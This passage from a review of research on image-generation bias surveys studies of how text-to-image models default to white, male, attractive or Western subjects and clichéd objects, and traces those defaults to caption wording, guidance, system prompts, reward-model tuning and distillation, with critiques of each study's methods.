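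The same images show that the language of the prompt can change a default. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew white faces for 68% of the English prompts and 97% of the German ones. DALL-E 3 was the least skewed, but white was still its largest group, at 43% in English and 46% in German. The other models drew white faces for 68% to 91% of the English prompts.

#### Models released in 2026

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied how attractive image models make people by default. They tested 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Their prompts named a sex, an occupation, and a race, ethnicity or nationality, but didn't say how good-looking the person should be. They used three programs that score attractiveness to compare 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real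 people, and asked 550 US adults to rate a sample of 1,374 faces from 1 to 7.

The human raters found the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images more attractive than the photographs. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the generators' faces scored between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher. The scoring programs mostly gave the same result, but an audit that relied on them alone would have reported that the gap was shrinking, which the human ratings do not support. By the programs' measure, Midjourney's gap fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, and Nano Banana 2 had no gap. The human raters put Midjourney's gap at 0.97 points for version 6 and 1.62 for version 8, and they also rated Nano Banana 2's faces above the photographs.

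All three programs gave their lowest scores to faces from prompts for Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian people. Such programs may score white faces higher in general, so Alvero and colleagues ran them on the photographs too. With the program trained on the SCUT dataset, the White–Black gap was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. The other two programs also showed a wider gap in the generated images. A constant bias in the programs would have produced similar gaps in both, so the generators seem to be adding to the gap.

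This audit measures how the models draw people whose sex and race the user has specified. A large-scale count of who GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 draws for the prompt "a person" would be more useful than another comparison of old Stable Diffusion versions.

### Objects and places

Images of household objects can show a regional default even when there are no people in them. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images of each of several household objects from a plain prompt ("a photo of a kitchen"), and further sets with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added. They then compared each plain image's embedding with the average embedding for each continent. North America was the closest match for 96% of kitchens, 99% of front doors and all backyards. Europe was not an option, so European-looking kitchens would presumably have counted as North American too. The test is therefore better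 evidence of a default to homes in rich Western countries than of a specifically American default.

In the same study, adding a nationality changed details the prompt didn't mention. Prompts for an American man "with his car" produced a shiny new car, while those for Ethiopian and Iraqi men produced broken ones. These are a few striking examples from 2022 rather than counts of how often this happens.

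In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a systematic audit called SODA. They used five models: GPT Image 1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and the much older SDXL. The objects were cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. Each model drew each object 20 times from a base prompt ("car, one product only, no people") and 20 times for each of nine groups ("car for women, one product only, no people"), for a total of 8,000 images.

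The audit then works in three steps:

1. A model judge looks at a sample of the images without knowing the groups and proposes attributes on which they differ, such as a car's body type. Four fixed attributes, including colour, apply to every object.
2. The judge assigns a value for every attribute to every image. A human checker agreed with 92.3% of a sample of 1,040 values.
3. For each attribute, the audit compares the spread of values in two sets of images, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

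$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

$v$ runs over the possible values, and $M$ is the average of the two distributions. The result is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of values and 1 if they have no value in common. Suppose half of a model's plain cars are black and half are silver, all its cars for men are black, and all its cars for women are pink. The divergence from the plain cars is then about 0.31 for the men's cars and 1 for the women's, so the plain cars are more like the men's.

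The most extreme real result, similar to this example, was for car body types, where the divergence between men and women reached the maximum of 1, with mostly sedans for men and compacts or hatchbacks for women. Across all models and objects, the base images were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). Choi and colleagues infer that a supposedly neutral object is implicitly one for middle-aged white people.

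This may be partly because the phrase "for middle-aged people" changes the picture very little. Products such as toasters are rarely advertised to that age group, so the phrase has few visual associations, whereas "for elderly people" suggests large buttons. A small divergence could therefore mean either that the default suits middle-aged people or that the model mostly ignores the phrase. The ranking of groups was also only moderately consistent across models and objects, with an average correlation of 0.37.

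Naming a group often produced very uniform images. FLUX.2 Pro drew only rose gold laptops for women, and GPT Image 1 drew only chocolate-brown teddy bears for Black people. Choi and colleagues count 852 cases (26.6%) in which all 20 images shared the same value for an attribute. That percentage matches a total of 3,200 cases, or eight attributes for each of the 400 sets of images. But two of the attributes are whether text appears on the object and whether it appears in the background, and 20 product shots without background text don't show a stereotype. The percentage is therefore weaker evidence of stereotyping than examples like the rose gold laptops.

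Some other results may be misreadings of words. Qwen-Image drew white cars for white people and black backpacks for Black people, which could be a stereotype but could equally come from treating the adjective as a colour. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups for "cup for women". These fit the prompt, which didn't mention drinking, though Choi and colleagues call this the most extreme bias in their study.

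The form of the stereotype also depended on the model. GPT Image 1 put text on the objects, such as "Latinx Time" on a clock, while Qwen-Image printed faces of people from the group on them. Imagen 4 and SDXL looked more varied, but 22% and 56% of their images, respectively, broke the instruction to show one product and no people, so some of the variety came from errors. When Choi and colleagues repeated the audit on Nano Banana 2, it also drew rose gold laptops for women. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes made the objects for different groups more alike, but in two of three models it also reduced the variety of objects.

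#### National stereotypes

A prompt that names a nationality leaves open which of many possible people or scenes the model will draw. Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ViSAGe* for 135 nationalities, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. They took 1,994 attributes from a published collection of stereotypes in text and kept the 385 that all three annotators thought a picture could show, such as "sombrero" but not "kind". The model then drew 15 images per nationality, and annotators marked the attributes they could see, choosing from a list that mixed that nationality's stereotypes with an equal number of random visual attributes.

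If annotators saw an attribute $a$ listed next to the images $n_a$ times and selected it $k_a$ times, its likelihood is $k_a/n_a$. The stereotypical tendency of a nationality is the average likelihood of its stereotypes $S$ divided by the average for the random attributes $R$:

$$\theta = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in S}\,(k_a/n_a)}{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in R}\,(k_a/n_a)}$$

For Bangladeshis, the attribute "poor" had a likelihood of 0.5. If a nationality's stereotypes had an average likelihood of 0.3 and its random attributes 0.1, $\theta$ would be 3. Jha and colleagues report an average $\theta$ of about 3, and a $\theta$ of 27 for Nigerians.

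This ratio doesn't measure how common the stereotypes are, since 0.03 against 0.01 also gives 3. It becomes infinite when annotators never select a random attribute, as happened for Togolese, Swedes and Danes, so the highest values may reflect a tiny denominator more than frequent stereotypes. A more basic problem is that the list of stereotypes includes physical descriptions, such as "dark" for Sudanese people. A reasonable portrait of a Sudanese person would usually match that description but not most random attributes, so part of the factor of three reflects accuracy rather than stereotyping.

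A second test in *ViSAGe* avoids some of this. Jha and colleagues generated images from prompts that combined the nationality with either a stereotype ("a poor Bangladeshi person") or some other attribute. For 121 of the 135 nationalities (90%), the images from the plain prompt were more similar to the stereotyped images than to the others, though this count doesn't show how much more similar.

Annotators in the United States can recognise a sombrero, but they are less likely to notice that a costume comes from the wrong country. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) had people judge pictures of their own cultures. They ran 13 prompts, such as a birthday party or a person in a given country, three times each for eight countries in Google's Gemini, producing 312 images. Each country's images were judged by a member of the research team from that country and two or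 three others from the same culture.

The judges saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images, and found half of those demeaning. Images of birthday parties in Ireland included leprechaun hats and shamrocks, which are associated with St Patrick's Day. Mexican judges recognised Day of the Dead decorations from the Pixar film *Coco*. Prompts for Kampala, Uganda's capital, produced rural scenes and grass-thatched huts.

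Judges from several countries also found elements of other cultures in pictures of their own. An outfit meant to be Kazakh combined Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian features, and South Korean scenes contained Chinese and Japanese elements. One "Swiss" person wore Bavarian lederhosen. The two French-speaking Swiss judges found that picture mostly or fully coherent, and only the German-speaking one objected. Almost any automatic judge and most human ones would miss such mistakes.

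The 75% figure is much less reliable than the individual observations. There were only 16 outside judges, recruited through convenience sampling, and 13 were women. Judges from the same culture often disagreed. The Nigerian and South Korean judges agreed less often than expected by chance on whether an image was stereotyped. The Swiss judges all called every image stereotyped but found none demeaning. They said the pictures showed the idealised Switzerland of the country's own tourist advertising. Ugandan judges found 60% of their images demeaning, and one worried that such pictures would keep tourists away.

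Models therefore tend to draw a Western scene when the prompt names no country, and tourist clichés when it does. In workshops for the same project, "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs.

### Pictures that unrelated prompts have in common

The defaults so far all relate at least loosely to the prompt, as when a request for a car for women still produces a car. But Midjourney sometimes returns nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts, and Simonen and colleagues call these pictures default images. They first wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney 6.1 was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Each prompt produced four images, and two of the researchers sorted all 520 by eye and found ten recurring pictures. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with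 a bird where a hat would be.

In this part of the study, every prompt used the same seed. When the researchers changed the seed, a prompt gave different pictures that shared only some motifs, and they concede that a viewer might not connect them. Some of the similarity therefore came from starting with identical noise. The noise seems to have more influence with the unfamiliar word than it would with a familiar one.

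To see whether ordinary users get default images too, Simonen and colleagues collected 189,432 short prompts, of at most 25 characters, from Midjourney's public chat channels between July 2022 and March 2025. These came with 757,728 images. The method looks for pictures that are alike and then discards those whose prompts are alike:

1. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups images that lie very close together, separately for each major version of Midjourney. A cluster needs at least three images.
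2. The first filter removes clusters whose prompts share words. If $M$ is the number of prompts in a cluster and $\text{freq}(w)$ is the number that contain the word $w$, the filter computes

$$L = \max_w \frac{\text{freq}(w)}{M}$$

 and drops the cluster if $L$ is 0.5 or more. Five pictures of dragons would go if three of their prompts contained the word "dragon".
3. A second filter handles synonyms. A language model embeds the prompts, and the cluster goes if their average similarity is above 0.3. This removes a cluster built on "labrador" and "dog".

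The first filter also removes any cluster with fewer than three different prompts, because every word in such a cluster appears in at least half of its prompts.

The method found 4,715 clusters containing 36,243 images, just under 5% of the total. The median cluster had five images, and the largest had 100. Common motifs included a person climbing an endless staircase and a town on a floating island. Each major version of Midjourney had its own set of motifs, though some motifs appeared in more than one version. The ten pictures from the first experiment did not appear in the clusters. This is consistent with the role of the seed, since most users' seeds are random.

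Simonen and colleagues warn against reading the 5% as the share of default images on Midjourney, because it depends on the length limit and the thresholds. It could be too low, since a strict similarity threshold can easily miss a varied motif. It could also be too high, because only 47% of the prompts were in English and the second filter used a mainly English language model. The filter might treat "dog" and its Italian translation "cane" as unrelated, and two similar pictures of dogs would then count toward a default image. There is also no estimate of how many small clusters would arise by coincidence among so many pictures. The large clusters, which stayed stable when the researchers changed the settings, are safer evidence.

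### One phenomenon or several?

Models use a much smaller range of images than the prompt allows, as the results for people, objects and Midjourney's stock pictures show. The images they produce most often vary a great deal between models and versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women where GPT Image 1.5 drew men, Qwen-Image printed faces where GPT Image 1 printed slogans, and Midjourney's stock pictures changed from one version to the next. A statement about what "AI" draws by default is therefore usually true only of a particular model in a particular year. The main exception is that white people were the largest group in every audit that counted race when the prompt didn't specify it, from DALL-E 2 to GPT Image 1.5.

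The two kinds of repetition are only partly similar. The default for "a person" recurs across different noise with the same prompt, while Lady-Birdhead recurs across different prompts with the same noise, so a model could easily have one problem without the other.

Stereotypes and default images also come from different kinds of prompts. "Person" and "engineer" are among the most common words in training captions, whereas default images appear when a prompt contains hardly anything the model recognises. In Simonen and colleagues' tests, adding familiar words to such a prompt removed the default image. Training on more Tagalog captions should help with an unknown Tagalog word, but training on more pictures of engineers won't reduce the stereotype if the new pictures have the same skew as the old ones.

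The figures of 96% white faces, 75% stereotyped scenes and 5% clustered images also can't be ranked by severity, because they don't share a scale. Images of occupations can be compared with workforce statistics, even if people disagree about whether models should match them. The only sensible standard for a Kazakh costume is what Kazakhs say about it, and they may not agree. Nobody needs to know the correct frequency for a town on a floating island, because the fault is that it appears in response to several unrelated prompts.

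## Where do the defaults come from, and what strengthens them?

A default can enter a text-to-image system, or grow stronger, at several points. The training pictures may already contain it, the sampler can strengthen it, and a language model can write it into the prompt. Later training that makes the pictures more pleasing (preference tuning) or faster to produce (distillation) can make them less varied still. To show that one of these is a cause, researchers have to change it, keep the rest fixed and see whether the pictures change. They have done this for sampler settings, system prompts, preference tuning and distillation. For the training data of large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, because retraining such a model on different pictures is very expensive.

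### Training pictures and their captions

The obvious explanation for a male engineer is that most engineers in the training pictures are men. Early comparisons suggested that this wasn't enough, because the generated pictures were even more lopsided than the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked into this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Those models are now old, but their training data, a collection of captioned web images called LAION-5B, was open to search. For each occupation, the study defines bias amplification as

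$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in training images whose captions mention the occupation. A positive value means that the output is further from an even split than the training data.

In their example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification is $|10 - 50| - |25 - 50| = 15$ points. But in the training images, 40% of the engineers are women when the caption states the person's gender, and only 10% are when it doesn't. (An equal mix of the two gives the overall 25%.) A test prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't state a gender either, so the captions without one are the fairer comparison. Against those, the amplification is $|10 - 50| - |10 - 50| = 0$, which means the model has reproduced the proportion of women found with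 that kind of caption.

The two kinds of caption differ because people tend to mention what a reader wouldn't assume. A photograph of a man repairing a car might be captioned "a mechanic", and one of a woman "a female mechanic". In LAION, the captions stated the gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them showing women. If we remove those whose captions state a gender, 64 women and 560 men remain, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. Pictures captioned with just the word "mechanic" therefore show men more often than pictures of mechanics as a whole. Across occupations, the more common women were, the less often captions specified that a person was female (a correlation of −0.46).

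The same habit might explain some defaults for objects, since hardly anyone mentions in a caption that a wine glass is filled to the usual level, but Seshadri and colleagues didn't test this.

They did measure how much the choice of captions matters. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, and compared them with 500 training images per occupation, chosen in four different ways:

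| Captions of the training images | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Only those that don't state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, and no stated gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Choosing training captions similar to the prompts removes differences other than gender. For instance, a "president" in the training captions may run a company or a basketball team, whereas the model generated heads of state when prompted with only that word.

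About a third of the original 12.57 points of amplification remains in version 1.4, and the amount varies by prompt. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone, which chance could explain, but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" someone. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This somewhat understates the problem, because many of the captions state a gender and the model followed them 98% of the time. With only the captions that don't state one, amplification was 2.05 points, still more than chance would produce. Some of the remainder could come from CLIP, the text encoder, whose training data isn't public.

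The averages may miss part of the problem because they leave out any occupation whose majority gender switched between the training data and the output. For example, they would exclude a job where women were 55% of the training images and 30% of the generated ones, even though that kind of change makes a model's output more male overall.

Low amplification doesn't make a skew acceptable, but it helps to locate the source, which here is largely the wording of captions.

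None of this involved training Stable Diffusion on different pictures. The closest experiment is in *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026), which trained much smaller models on datasets with a known skew. In one dataset, each handwritten digit had its own background colour in 90% of the pictures. The models learned the link between digit and colour, which could only have come from the data. How strongly the link appeared in their output depended on the sampler.

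### Guidance and other sampler settings

The sampler is the procedure that uses the trained network to turn noise into a picture. With classifier-free guidance, it runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. It then exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

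At $w = 0$ there is no guidance. (Many programs quote $1 + w$ instead, so a setting of 4 in such a program means $w = 3$.)

In an idealised model, guidance changes the probability of each image $x$ to

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

An image gains if it is more likely for this prompt than for prompts in general. The formula can be applied to a single attribute, such as whether the person is a man. If the attribute has a share $q$ among images for the prompt and a share $r$ among all images, the odds of seeing it become

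$$\frac{\tilde{q}}{1-\tilde{q}} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1+w} \Big/ \left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose that without guidance, 80% of the lawyers a model draws would be men, and that 50% of all the people it draws are men. The odds that a lawyer is a man start at 4 to 1. Without any change to the network, guidance at $w = 1$ raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94% men, and guidance at $w = 3$ raises them to 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

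The formula also implies that guidance strengthens only features that are more common with the prompt than without it. If 80% of all the people the model draws were also men, the two factors would cancel and the share of men among lawyers would stay at 80%. For a job with 70% men, in a model that draws 80% men overall, guidance would lower the share to about 58% at $w = 1$. Guidance therefore explains male lawyers better than it explains something that appears equally often whatever the prompt.

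Real guided sampling only approximates this. It corrects a noisy image step by step instead of drawing finished images from the sharpened distribution, and a picture has many attributes that change together. The percentages show the direction of the effect and roughly why it can be large, but they don't predict what a given model will do.

Roos and colleagues varied the sampler settings on fixed models, using the coloured digits and a small set of face photographs in which most young people are women and most old people are men. With stronger guidance, more of the output followed the pattern in the dataset. The same trained model produced less bias than its training data when weak guidance was combined with few steps, and more when guidance was strong. This is evidence from an intervention, but only on small models. The study didn't vary guidance in Stable Diffusion.

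Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used between 6 and 250 denoising steps. As the number of steps went up, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one image in 20 to one in 77. The 250-step runs had only 673 usable images, about nine of them showing women, but sampling error is unlikely to put the true share of women above about 2.5%, which is half the share at 6 steps. An automatic quality score levelled off early while the share of men continued to rise, so the extra steps increased the skew with little gain in measured quality.

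Some samplers also add fresh noise between steps. On the digits, adding more of it produced more pictures with the usual colour, except when it was added at the very start or near the end. Roos and colleagues suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common outcome, so the added noise is more likely to move a picture from a rare path to a common one than the reverse.

That can't explain the lawyer images, because the sampler there added no noise. The study suggests that numerical error was the cause, since a sampler taking a few large steps follows the learned path less accurately and ends up at rare outcomes more often. But in the digit experiment, the number of steps made no difference unless the sampler also added noise, so the two results don't quite agree and the mechanism is still a guess. If numerical error is the cause, the 98.7% share of men is closer to what the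 network learned, and the extra women at low step counts were an accident of inaccurate sampling. Roos and colleagues had no figure for the share of men among the lawyers in LAION, so neither number shows that the model amplified an imbalance in its training data.

### Language models that read the prompt

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, asked whether stereotypes are stronger in systems that process the prompt with a full language model. Their benchmark, CompBias, has 1,024 prompts covering 256 occupations at four levels of detail. The first level gives only the occupation ("a botanist"). The second adds a demographic attribute ("an Asian botanist"), and the third adds an activity ("an Asian botanist is listening to music"). The fourth and most detailed is a long description that a language model writes from the occupation alone.

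Eight image models each generated ten pictures per prompt. Park and colleagues count four as based on a language model: Qwen-Image, SANA1.5, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2. The other four were two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of FLUX.1. A judge model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, skipping any attribute the prompt specified. The bias score is a version of the fairness discrepancy, and runs from 0 when all categories have equal shares to 1 when every picture falls in the same category.

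The systems based on language models produced more skewed output at every level, but also matched the prompts better. Both scores rose as the prompts became more detailed. With one of the judges, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.773 for bare occupations to 0.861 for expanded prompts, and Qwen-Image from 0.848 to 0.881, so the gap shrank from 0.075 to 0.020.

These scores look closer to the maximum than they should. The study uses three gender categories. If the score is the usual distance divided by the maximum possible distance, a model that drew equal numbers of men and women, and nobody in the third category, would still score about 0.5 for gender.

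The comparison between the two groups of models is correlational, and the groups also differ in training data, size and age, any of which could affect the skew. The ranking also isn't very stable. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext scored higher (0.886) than SANA1.5 (0.859), although it belongs to the supposedly less biased group. With different age categories, SANA1.5 scored lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Qwen-Image scored highest in all of these checks.

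Qwen-Image may simply produce little variety of any kind. *Phased DMD* (2025), a paper on making image models faster, tested three base models on short descriptions with eight seeds each, and attributed a disappointing result on Qwen-Image to the base model's limited diversity. A model that produces nearly the same picture from every seed will get a high bias score regardless of who is in it.

The expanded prompts show more directly how a language model can introduce a default. When Qwen2.5 expanded a prompt that named only an occupation, it often added words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s".

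#### What the system prompt contributes

Park and colleagues trace much of the bias to the system prompt, which they tested by removing it. In Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, as they ran them, the language model reads the system prompt and the user's prompt together and passes the resulting embeddings to the image generator, without writing a new prompt. When they removed the system prompt, the difference between how close occupation embeddings were to masculine words and to feminine words became smaller. When they had the language model turn its internal representation back into text, that text also contained far fewer gendered words.

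The pictures barely changed, though. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, whose score for gender alone rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The default system prompt therefore seems to play only a small role, and most of the bias must come from elsewhere. Replacing it with instructions written to counter stereotypes reduced bias more, so the pictures do respond to the system prompt, but this doesn't show that the default prompt caused the bias.

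Park and colleagues also report that the decoded text and the generated images agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. They take this as a sign that assumptions pass from the text stage into the image. Without a figure for chance agreement, the 64% is hard to interpret. If three quarters of the texts described men, three quarters of the images showed men, and the two were unrelated, they would still agree on gender in $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of cases. The image generator also never receives the decoded text, which Park and colleagues treat only as a diagnostic probe.

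### Training on what people prefer

After the main training, developers often tune an image model toward pictures that people like, usually with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between images to score new ones. Developers also use these scores to choose training pictures, pick the best of several outputs and compare models, so a bias in the scores can affect a system in several places.

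In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. For occupations, the scores partly followed US employment figures, with men's faces scoring higher for jobs that men mostly hold and women's for jobs that women mostly hold. But men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs that women mostly hold, and the reverse didn't happen. Two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked white people highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest".

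They then tested how raising the score changes the images. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they searched for starting noise that made a fast image model produce, say, an Asian woman. Then they adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, without changing the prompt or the model. With HPS, 89.2% of the people who were not white at the start were white at the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who were white at the start nearly always stayed white.

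The search had deliberately found unusual noise, so almost any change to it might bring back the model's usual white doctor, whether or not it raised the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also ran the procedure in reverse, to lower the score. Non-white people then tended to stay non-white, so the direction of the score matters. However, CLIP also supplied the race labels, and HPS is a tuned version of CLIP, so raising the HPS score might shift the labels somewhat more than it shifts the faces.

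Optimising for another reward model, PickScore, made pictures more sexual. The share that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Because the models' weights stayed the same, all these results show the direction in which optimising for the scores changes pictures, but not how far tuning has moved any released model.

#### Tuning one model with different scores

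Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, did change the weights, though in a model that generates video. They tuned copies of one base model with different reward models, all of which score still images. The test prompts described 42 everyday activities and named an ethnicity but no gender, as in "an East Asian person is baking cookies". The paper reports gender as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, which the table converts to a percentage of men. The middle column shows how much higher, in standard deviations, the reward model scored pictures of men than pictures of women.

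| Reward model used for tuning | Scores for men minus scores for women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

This is the clearest evidence that preference tuning can change a default, because the copies began identical and ended with very different splits. Tuning doesn't always make the imbalance worse, since three of the five reward models moved the output toward an even split.

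However, a stronger preference in the reward model doesn't necessarily produce a larger change in the images. HPSv2.1 was almost neutral, yet it reduced the share of men slightly more than a reward model built to prefer women. Cai and colleagues' results for HPSv2.1 and PickScore seem to contradict their argument that a neutral reward would only reinforce the imbalance in the base model.

Cai and colleagues trace the preferences back to the people who compared the pictures. In the data behind HPSv2.0, annotators preferred men for 18 of 26 activities, and in the data behind PickScore they preferred women for 11 of 18. Both counts are weak evidence, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as 11 to 7 would be common. The two purpose-built reward models are stronger evidence, because Cai and colleagues set the labels themselves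 and the preference carried through to the videos.

They report ethnicity as deviations from an equal share among seven groups, but some values are below −1/7, which is impossible on that definition. The numbers add up if the baseline is an equal share among only the groups that appeared. On that reading, white people were 89% of those drawn for "a person" before tuning, and 87%, 93% and 88% after tuning with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. The number of groups that appeared fell from four to two with either version of HPS and rose to five with PickScore. Tuning therefore changed the gender balance a great deal but left the white share roughly the same.

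A scoring model's effect in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict how a released product tuned with it will behave. In the experiment, tuning with HPSv2.1 alone strongly reduced the share of men. T2V-Turbo, a public video model, was tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other scoring models, yet its share of men was 92%, compared with 88% for the model it builds on.

Tuning on such scores may also explain the flattering faces that Alvero and colleagues found in every generator they could test with human raters. Their audit compared finished systems, though, so it can't separate the effects of tuning from those of the choice of training pictures.

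#### Selecting attractive training pictures

Developers can also use a score earlier, to choose a model's training pictures. The LAION aesthetic score, for example, rates an image without using its caption. Even a moderate difference in how often a filter keeps each group can change the proportions. If it kept 30% of the pictures of young people and 20% of those of old people, an even mix would become 60% young and 40% old.

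There is little direct evidence that aesthetic filtering creates or strengthens defaults. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more training than version 1.4 on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of higher-quality pictures, and Seshadri and colleagues found slightly less amplification in it (12.07 points against 12.57). That counts against a large effect on gender in occupations. But both versions had some of this training, and the comparison doesn't cover age or beauty, where an aesthetic filter seems more likely to matter. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that raising the aesthetic score in one model made pictures of women more sexual than pictures of men, so the score isn't neutral. Testing whether filtering by that score affects defaults would still require two models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

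### Distillation

Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to imitate a slow one, the teacher. The student typically needs four steps, while the teacher needs 28 or more. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety this loses. For each of 100 prompts, they generated ten images from different noise and calculated diversity as one minus the average similarity between the images' embeddings.

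| Model | Diversity before distillation | Diversity after | Preference score (HPS) before | Preference score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.2895 | 0.3094 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.2851 | 0.3040 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.3033 | 0.3128 |

All three models lost variety after distillation, and FLUX.1-dev lost about a third of it. Their preference scores rose, so a developer who watched only those scores would conclude that the models had improved.

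A common method, distribution matching, makes this kind of loss cheap. It tries to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{student}}(x)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}$$

The sum weights each kind of image by how often the student generates it, so an image that the student never generates adds nothing. Suppose a teacher generates 80% men and 20% women for some prompt. A student that generates only men gets a penalty of $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. If the formula measured the difference in the other direction, the penalty for leaving out women would be infinite. A perfect copy would get a penalty of zero, but a student with four steps can't copy perfectly, and this formula penalizes leaving out rare images less than generating bad ones.

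Distilled models lose most of their diversity in the first step. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) compared Stable Diffusion XL with its distilled versions. The distilled models largely fixed the composition in one step, while the original needed about 30% of its steps. When the original did the first step and a distilled model did the rest, the images were more varied than those from the original alone. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They replaced only the distilled model's first step with the corresponding steps from the original model, and diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312 overall and increased for 98 of the 100 prompts.

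These interventions show that the distilled model can still produce the missing pictures. As further support, Gandikota and Bau found that small add-ons trained to control attributes such as age or smiling in the original model also worked in the distilled versions without retraining. The distilled models seem to have kept the range of concepts but lost the ability to produce that range from different starting noise.

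Distillation changes the network so that four steps reliably produce a typical picture. This doesn't contradict the finding that fewer steps gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 more female lawyers, because in that experiment the network stayed the same and the sampler followed it less accurately.

Guidance can also affect distilled models through their teachers. The students in the table ran without guidance, but they were trained to imitate teachers that used it. Tang and colleagues varied the teacher's guidance while training a small correction to a student's first step. Raising the setting from 1 to 10 reduced the student's diversity from 0.313 to 0.287 and generally improved its scores for preference and prompt following. The effect is modest, but Tang and colleagues measured it in a much more recent text-to-image model than the small ones in which Roos and colleagues varied guidance.

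Not every part of distillation narrows the output. *SenseFlow* (2025) describes a method with an extra network that pushes the student toward pictures people prefer, and reports that this network changed diversity only mildly. The distilled FLUX.1-dev in the table, a SenseFlow model, lost a third of its variety compared with its teacher, so most of that loss must come from other parts of the method.

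A distilled model could lose variety in pose and lighting without strengthening stereotypes, for example if it still drew the same proportion of women. The embeddings that Tang and colleagues used don't separate these two effects. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social bias, provides some evidence about stereotypes specifically. It tested three distilled versions of Stable Diffusion XL (Lightning, LCM and Turbo), and all three did worse than the original on both of its bias measures. Their developers used different distillation methods, so the result probably isn't specific to one method. With Turbo, adding "South Asian" to the prompt "tennis player" made the players mostly men, while the gender balance held for other groups.

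## What happens when the prompt asks for the opposite of a stereotype?

The simplest way to avoid a default is to state the missing detail. A user who keeps getting male doctors can ask for "a woman doctor". This often works, but some stereotypes appear even when the prompt asks for their opposite.

### Black doctors and white children

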